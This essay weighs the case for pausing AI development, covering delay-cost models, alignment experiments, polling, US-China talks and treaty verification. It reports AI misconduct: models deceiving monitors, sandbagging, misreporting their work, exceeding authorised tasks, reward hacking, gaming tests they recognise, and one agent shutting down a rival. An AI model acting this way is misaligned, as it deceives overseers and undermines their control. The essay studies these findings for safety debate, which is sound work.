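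However, Bostrom's simplification overstates the harm of short delays. It treats an average of 40 years left to live as if one person in 40 died each year. Most people now alive are fairly young, and the real death rate is about 0.75% a year, less than a third of his figure. If risk falls 10% a year, his formula favors waiting when the risk is above about 19%. With the real death rate, that threshold drops to about 6%. Someone who put the risk at 10% would then want to wait roughly five years, even if they cared only about people now alive.

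Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. He doesn't think everyone acts purely from self-interest, since an old person may want to wait for a grandchild's sake. Häggström, who is 58, opposes a rush partly because he fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### How much to count future generations

Bostrom originally planned to include future generations in his analysis, but he set that part aside and says he may never write it. When readers challenged him, he said he would not claim that counting only existing people is the correct approach. He also noted that voters and governments already give little weight to people in future millennia, or even to people in other countries today. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't give individuals a reason to think the same way.

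Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent future people from being born. If 100 billion more people would otherwise be born, the deaths during a ten-year halt are about 0.5% of the lives at stake rather than 7%, and *c* falls to 0.005. The halt in the 10% example is then worthwhile again by a comfortable margin. So two people who agree about every risk in that example can disagree about the halt if only one of them counts future generations.

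Waiting carries risk even when future generations are counted. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carried a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, and superintelligence would have removed them, ten years of waiting would add about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these background dangers against the danger of launching. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as a year of background danger would lower the chance of surviving until launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. On this view, a permanent ban would be a great loss, since it would give up whatever superintelligence could do for everyone born later.

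In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income, they should run it for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times as rich and would have taken a one in three chance of extinction. But nobody knows the yearly risk, and if it is 2%, they should shut AI down immediately.

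Jones doubts that satisfaction rises this steadily with income. Under a common alternative assumption, extra income loses its value much faster, and at a 1% yearly risk it is best to run AI for only 4.5 years, for a total risk of 4%. In a second model, society adopts AI once and takes the whole risk at that moment. Under the same assumption about income, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. It rises only to about 7% if AI makes everyone infinitely rich, because money can make people only so much better off. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%, because a longer life is very valuable even to people who have all the money they can use.

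Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on what AI does for health. If AI only makes people rich, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later generation. But Jones compares AI with never having it. After a temporary halt, later generations could still live longer, though they would have to wait. His figures are therefore a better guide to a permanent ban than to a pause, and he says it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered any further.

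Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code, which had settled on answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. In the corrected version, some pause was best in certain cases. Such calculations are easy to get wrong, and their inputs are mostly guesses.

The harm from delay also depends on what a halt forbids. Grace thinks narrow AI for medicine could do a lot for longevity without the dangerous kind of system, though she notes that others disagree. Bostrom accepts that an independent breakthrough against ageing would change his results. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, they could sensibly wait 50 years for safer AI. So a ban on superintelligence alone would probably do less harm than one on most AI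 research, and someone can support it at a lower *p*.

### Conclusions that need a higher probability

Grace uses simple games to ask when a country or company should race. In one of them, two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI, and a player who builds gives up one unit. If only one builds, it takes all ten of the other's units. But if either builds, both may lose everything. Grace sets the chance of that at 50% and finds that each player should build if the other will and hold back otherwise.

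With Grace's payoffs, each player should build regardless of what the other does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and copy the other if it is between 45% and 90%. A player should hold back even when the other builds only if the chance is above 90%. If extinction is ten times as bad as being robbed by the rival, the lower limit drops to about 8%, but the upper limit stays at 90%. This is because holding back would not save a player whose rival builds anyway, so it makes sense only if there is almost nothing left to win.

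In this game, stopping alone makes sense only if catastrophe is nearly certain, but an agreement to stop together can be stable at a fairly moderate risk. At any level of risk, both players are better off if neither builds than if both do. Grace made up the payoffs and doesn't claim that they match the real world.

She also gives a case in which it is best not to race even though the risks are much lower. Unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing extinction and a further 7% chance of permanently fixing mediocre values in place. The opponent puts everything into getting there first and would use the technology somewhat less wisely, but half of any safety work carries over to the opponent. On these assumptions, a player should put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because a rival who wins with half the safety measures is better than either side winning with none. Whether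 catastrophe must be nearly certain to justify stopping alone therefore depends partly on whether the rival would use the safety research.

The calculation has so far left out the risk of war. Under Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, countries would be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, which could lead to a wider conflict. In the 10% example, the halt's net benefit was only 0.005 after subtracting the loss from delay. A war that killed half of humanity would be a loss of 0.5, so a 1% chance of such a war would cancel the whole benefit. Suppose instead that *p* is 95%, that a halt that holds would cut it to 50%, and that there is an even chance that it holds. The halt then reduces the risk by 0.225, which, after subtracting the loss from delay, is enough to justify up to a 43% chance of the same war. If enforcement were sure to cause the war and the halt still had only an even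 chance of holding, *p* would have to be 100% to offset the harm of the war, even if a halt that held removed all the danger from AI.

A moderate estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can therefore support a treaty with inspections, fines and export controls, and perhaps a very small risk of war. Supporting strikes on a nuclear power requires a much higher estimate, along with confidence that the strikes would work. Someone who counts future generations might accept nuclear war at a lower probability of AI catastrophe, since humanity could recover from a war but not from extinction. That person would be risking the lives of billions of people alive today, most of whom would not have agreed to it, on a guess about AI.

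High estimates also make it easier to dismiss the ways a pause can backfire, since a failed halt can add at most five percentage points to a risk of 95%. The decades-long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want requires a fairly high estimate too. Thirty years of deaths at today's rate would equal more than a fifth of the people now alive, so anyone who counts only those people needs a *p* of over 20% to support such a halt, and over 40% if there is only an even chance that governments maintain it.

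## What results on today's models show about alignment research

A long halt makes most sense if alignment research reduces the risk slowly. Experiments on current models are the most direct evidence of how quickly it does so, and people who want a halt cite many of the same experiments as people who don't. In nearly all of them, the researchers could still tell good behaviour from bad, but the danger MIRI describes begins when researchers can no longer do that.

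### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do one limited kind of alignment research. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve and assigned five agents to fix it. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the ones they were fixing.

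Each agent worked for up to 48 hours. It read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests whose questions the agent never saw. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method.

The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. If a model scored 0.4 on a test before training and 0.7 afterwards, out of a possible 1, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from each test using a geometric mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when a method does poorly on one test. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

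The agents improved the models on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also worked on a test withheld from them and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods mostly held up under Petri, an audit in which another AI invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents had only one test to optimise, the gains did not carry over to other tests. The approach seems to require a failure that people can already measure in several ways.

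The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

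In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. But the 20% averages six people's proposals, while the 85% averages the agents' best results over several runs. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues do not call even this a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 measured attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of three points, the highest score would overstate the truth by about eight points.

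The fixes also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities missed these drops because it could reliably detect only declines of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Supporters of continued research can point out that agents now find working fixes within hours, for very little money. If most alignment problems turn out to be measurable, Yudkowsky's thirty years could shrink a great deal. Advocates of a halt can answer that every failure in the study came with a public test, and that the fatal failure won't. Chen and colleagues partly agree, writing that agents have no target to work toward if a failure is new, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. They also expect harder failures to show up only in work lasting days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might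 then improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get. That would be a problem for the plan to automate alignment research, which needs alignment to stay ahead of general ability.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases the agent had trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No flagged method became a reported result. The reviewer was another copy of Opus 4.8, which could share the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models.

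### When the weaker model does the training

People worry about weaker overseers having to correct stronger models, which is the reverse of a frontier model correcting much weaker ones. Anthropic had already used Claude to look for ways to let weak models teach stronger ones, as described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In the August study, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

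This part of the study is the most relevant to systems more capable than their overseers, but Sonnet 5 was hardly weaker than the model it trained. It scores 156 on an index of general capability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had also received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The result would mean much more if it held at gaps of ten and then twenty points.

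### Models that know they are being tested

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to train OpenAI's models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users or secretly doing badly on a task. They taught the models to reason about a written rule against such behaviour before acting. On 26 tests unlike the training examples, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

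However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they did so more often after the training. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The thirtyfold drop therefore doesn't show how o3 would behave when it believed nobody was checking.

Models that are aware of being tested can behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a later study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in practice, so the test was useful for ranking models but a poor guide to how often any one of them would misbehave. OpenAI warns that later models may easily recognise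 a test environment that earlier models mistook for real use, and that evidence good enough for one generation may not be good enough for the next.

### Better behaved and harder to watch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor, because it is better at controlling the reasoning it writes out and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary text.

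These two findings are hard to separate. In a hypothetical case where each model seriously misbehaved in 100 tasks, and monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would be flagged half as often despite behaving no better. Tests that score what a model does, regardless of what it writes, are less prone to this problem. Even so, Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass, since it is also remarkably aware of being evaluated.

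Developers could lose this way of watching models if they choose model designs for efficiency. OpenAI built Astra partly with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

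Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had found the new model more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI found these problems before release, which is evidence that testing works, at least on models that misbehave openly enough to fail the tests. The results are also evidence that developers can't yet rely on one model's good behaviour to carry over to the next.

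OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading with each generation of models, so he takes the similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That inference is reasonable but unproven, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it.

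Companies' models differ widely in how often they reward hack, meaning that they pursue a high score instead of the task behind it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports early December results from the security firm Gray Swan, which found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can apparently train much of this behaviour away, at least where they test for it. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, has also become better at recognising tests.

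Paul Christiano drew a more pessimistic conclusion in lectures that November. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he thinks present methods produce models that want high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think developers can yet count on any proposed fix. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks the world should probably slow down now. He isn't calling for research to stop, and he leads a group working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely.

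Agents also acted outside their authorised scope on real systems during 2026, including in the four cases Anthropic reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Anthropic's own risk ratings

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In August it raised its rating to "low" after assessing Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and, when several agents competed in a shared workspace, shut down a rival agent.

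The rating could have risen even if alignment had improved a little, because the same flaw is more dangerous in a more capable model. But alignment and safeguards did not improve enough to offset the growth in capability, and that matters more for judging whether research is keeping up.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four grounds:

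- Experience with its earlier models makes this unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately bad training make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training it actually used makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Its tests of the models make it unlikely.

The overall verdict is stronger than any of the four. That is justified only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Models that recognise when they are being tested could weaken at least two at once, because Anthropic learned much of what it knows about earlier models by testing them. The company lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies will change suddenly with scale. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a hidden misalignment existed.

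Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That may well be true today, but the argument becomes less convincing as models improve. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company acknowledges a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring.

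METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI automating its own research was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

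### The easy version of the problem

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried. He expected developers to succeed if they only had to train away misbehaviour they could easily detect, a task he compared to building a steam engine. But he thought the real problem might be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that there was not yet much evidence to rule this out.

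Hubinger divides the problem in two. One part is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, which is hard because people can't check its work. In November 2025 he thought developers had not yet faced this, since a person could still read what a model did and judge it. In Transformer, Jan Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI's 2023 plan for automated alignment research, calls the present situation "easy mode" for the same reason.

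Developers had already faced the other half of the problem, making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, but Hubinger thought they had faced only an easy version of it. The misaligned models they had found wrote their intentions down, hid them badly and were fooled by made-up scenarios. Within ten months, OpenAI reported that Astra wrote down less that was incriminating, and tests on several models suggested that made-up scenarios were becoming less convincing. This half of the problem seems to be getting harder, although the behaviour of released models has improved on many measures.

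In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the likelihood of three ways that training could produce a catastrophic problem. He gave a 5–10% chance that training a model to predict text would be enough, and a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would accidentally bring out a misaligned character the model had learned to imitate. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because these tasks reward a system for gathering resources and influence.

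By late 2025 he had cut the figure for text prediction to 1–5%, because models had grown a great deal without text prediction producing an agent with its own goals. He still worried most about training on long tasks, because companies had not yet done much of it. The August study does not reduce this worry, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether their fixes would survive such training.

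Hubinger concludes that the field needs more research on the hard parts of alignment. He wants researchers to build models with known flaws, including flaws caused by training on long tasks, and use them to test ways of finding and preventing the same flaws in other models. He also wants better ways to read a network's internal workings, because a smarter model may be better at acting aligned in a test but isn't clearly better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. He supports automating the work, but says people must still understand the hard problems well enough to judge the results, and might not have time to finish in a race.

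MIRI accepts most of the same facts but concludes that development must stop. The disagreement is largely about whether a deliberately flawed model is similar enough to a dangerous one for findings about the first to apply to the second.

### Results that would change people's minds

If someone already knows the truth, or can compare how a model behaves in a test with how it behaves elsewhere, a result can show whether the model has improved or has only become better at hiding things.

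Advocates of a halt should become less confident if weaker overseers could repeatedly find flaws in stronger models. In one possible blind test, auditors with a weaker AI would try to pick out the models that had acquired hidden goals through long real-world tasks, without relying on the models' written reasoning. If the success rate stayed high as the gap in ability widened, it would be harder to argue that alignment methods fail on smarter systems. Yudkowsky and Soares could still answer that none of the models was able to take over, so the result would probably persuade them less than it would persuade people like Lisa Thiergart.

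Supporters of continued development should worry if a released model turned out to have hidden a serious flaw through every test. They should also worry if penalties for cheating kept producing better-hidden cheating, or if models became harder to monitor for another two generations and nobody had found a replacement for reading their reasoning. OpenAI already says it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading models' reasoning.

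Nobody on either side seems to have committed in advance to changing their recommendation if such results appeared. Companies have committed to some narrower tests, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it missed the standard for release. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman says his company always promised to act if abilities outstripped safety and alignment work, but he names no measurement that would show this. Hubinger's 2024 estimates come closest to an advance commitment, because he named specific dangers and lowered one figure when the evidence came in, but he did not say what would persuade him to support a halt. MIRI's condition for ending a halt, a drastic change in what humanity knows, is also hard to check.

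## Whether a halt could be agreed, checked and kept

Someone convinced that alignment research is falling behind can still oppose a halt because they expect governments to refuse one or to cheat. These are separate problems. Two governments might both want to stop but have no way to check on each other, or they might be able to check but have no way to deal with a third country that carries on. Engineers can help with the checking but not with persuading governments to want an agreement.

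### What voters say they want

In American polls, most people want AI to go more slowly, but few want it to stop. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a little under half said the same about competing with China. Majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

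CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, that offered a choice between slowing and stopping AI development. Most wanted to slow it and very few wanted to end it. But Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that a week earlier the progressive polling firm Data for Progress had surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found 68% in favour of the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% against.

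These results are compatible. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on something nobody has built yet, so a person who wants to keep using AI can support both parts. People would have to accept much more under a treaty with no end date that limited how many chips they could own. The published results don't show how many people would still agree if a halt meant slower medical progress, or if China might not join. They are good evidence that a politician could propose limits without offending most voters, but weaker evidence that voters would keep supporting the limits for twenty years.

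### Congress and the White House

Sanders and Casar's bills had not left committee by the November elections. The House oversight committee had one version and the Senate commerce committee had the other, The Standard reports. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

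He will have a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, called for the party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda from its first day in control. But Ansari holds no leadership post, and the election is hard to read as a vote for her demand. Voters who opposed AI data centres on local ballots were also worried about electricity bills, noise and pollution, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

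Control of Congress lets the Democrats hold hearings and schedule votes. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump, who holds office until January 2029, has dismissed calls to slow down because he thinks China would gain. His September accord with the companies relies on them to police themselves. Unless he changes his mind or enough Republicans break with him, a legally binding American pause before 2029 is very unlikely.

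He could change it quickly, though, and he wouldn't need a new department to act on it. In June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every user who was not an American national, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai, describes the episode. The order restricted access to finished models, not training, and was meant to keep an American advantage. Still, it shows how fast an administration that wants to stop something can do so with existing powers.

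Some AI companies are calling for pacing, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, The Brussels Times reports.

### The United States and China

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither statement mentions a limit on development.

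The incident channel could still matter, for example if one country's agents accidentally got into the other's power grid and the first country's government needed a way to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says the channel's value depends on whether the two sides define an incident and on who answers at each end.

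The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead.

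Published Chinese reactions to calls for a pause have been sceptical. In response to Anthropic's June statement, the Fudan researchers noted that the company had filed for a stock market listing days earlier and was about to release new models. They argued that no major state would choose to restrict a technology it considered vital to its security, and that rivals could use one company's call as a rhetorical weapon against each other. They are academics and don't speak for Beijing. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But neither government has agreed to slow down.

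Washington and Beijing may be able to strike a bargain. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Beijing might welcome a halt because it would stop the American lead from growing, and Washington might welcome one because it would stop China from catching up. But each side currently thinks it can do better without a deal. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips, and a government that believes its export controls are working has little reason to trade them for a treaty.

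### The Barbados summit

On 23 November the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents. His aim was "Not to stop innovation", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, so there would be no halt even if states did everything he asked.

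Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the result as a political appeal with no firm financial commitments and no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office in December. International talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, have gone on for more than a decade and had just been extended to 2028.

Small countries may have some influence as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every government that buys an AI system to have the right to switch it off. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed requiring companies to accept a set of security principles before selling in participating markets. These ideas would give companies that need foreign customers a reason to accept inspection, though neither would stop a training run in the United States.

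### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment for months, and that equipment can be traced. *AI Breakout Time*, a LessWrong post arguing that governments could enforce a pause, starts with the machines that print the most advanced chips. They cost about $400 million each, so their sales are much easier to trace than those of $40,000 chips, and governments could cut off new supply by stopping the one company that makes them. Existing chips would also need monitoring, but many have long paper trails because a business that hid $10 million of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

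In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check on each other if both were determined to have an agreement but each suspected the other of cheating. Both worked at MIRI but wrote in a personal capacity. They proposed tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because buildings are easier to hide than chips and several modest sites can train one model together. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

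Counting chips doesn't show what the chips are doing. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting:

1. The operator keeps a log of the work each chip does.
2. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trust, and check that the results match.
3. They estimate the total computing done by other means, such as the electricity the chips draw, and compare it with the log.
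4. The operator shows that the hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run.

Accounting for chip use is harder under a low limit on computation. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 97% of them, 216,000 would remain, enough for about 8 × 10²³ FLOP on chips that do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The data centre could secretly reach the American bill's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months and the MIRI team's treaty limit of 10²⁴ in less than six weeks. A strict treaty therefore needs much more precise accounting than a loose one, or much smaller unmonitored clusters.

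Other tools would make the chips harder to misuse. Operators could connect 128 chips at full speed but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to share the constant updates that a large training run needs. The time a chip takes to reply to servers in known places could show roughly where it is, though somebody who extracted its secret key could fake the reply. In another design, a sealed processor beside each chip would keep snapshots of the chip's memory, and the enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

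In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group the tools for detecting violations into six layers: features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each layer could detect cheating by itself, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six. The last three need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are, and frontier training needs a large workforce.

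Inspectors might also steal a company's code or weights, or pass them to a rival government, and whoever could disable chips remotely would have great power over everyone who uses them. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit monitoring to large clusters, use methods that check a claim without revealing the data behind it, and require several parties to approve any remote shutdown.

### What they could not see

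A few researchers with a small cluster can find a way to train models with fewer chips, and satellites and power meters would not detect their work. Fithian is confident because training runs are so large, with GPT-6 Astra probably taking more than 100,000 chips. If methods kept improving threefold a year, someone could match that run with about 3,700 chips of the same kind after three years and about 400 after five. Baker and colleagues designed their system for clusters of thousands of chips running for months, so it would not cover a run on 400 chips.

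Matching Astra would not advance the frontier, and a violator who wanted something stronger would need more. But the treaty would get harder to check every year, and a violator could spread the remaining work over several small sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The Fudan researchers make a related objection, that a missile silo is visible while a training run can take place inside a private data centre that looks the same from outside whether or not a run is under way. This is a problem for satellite monitoring, but much less so for inspectors with access to the building. The main obstacle is getting that access. The US military agreed in May to run eight technology companies' AI on classified networks, and no army will gladly let a rival's inspectors examine those.

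A limit on computing would still be easier to verify between rival states than the checkpoints Amodei wants. For a checkpoint, each government would have to confirm that the other had tested the right model, that the model had not been altered since, and that the tests were meaningful. Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is at an early stage. But Baker and colleagues warn that a model could be dangerous even if inspectors proved beyond doubt that it had stayed under the computing limit.

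### How many years the tools need

Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that governments could start physical inspections immediately. They expected one version of the sealed processor to take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could add it to existing chips. They thought the vast majority of the other methods needed "years of R&D first", and urged early work on several, including data centres that both sides trust. In their summary, Baker and colleagues list the unsolved problems without estimating when researchers will solve them, and say that people could probably get round the chip-based tools until then.

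By the two-year estimate, the tools would have been ready in November 2026 if well-funded work had started at once. That autumn, Fithian still described them as under development. Governments that wanted a halt soon would therefore have to begin with inspectors, cameras and informants, and accept more intrusion than they would need later. Scher and Thiergart think greater access can often replace missing technology. They conclude that governments with substantial political will could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even if they needed one very soon. That conclusion is fairly encouraging, but mainly for people who expect a crisis to frighten Washington and Beijing into acting.

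### What happens to a country that refuses

The best-known passage on enforcement is in Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary.

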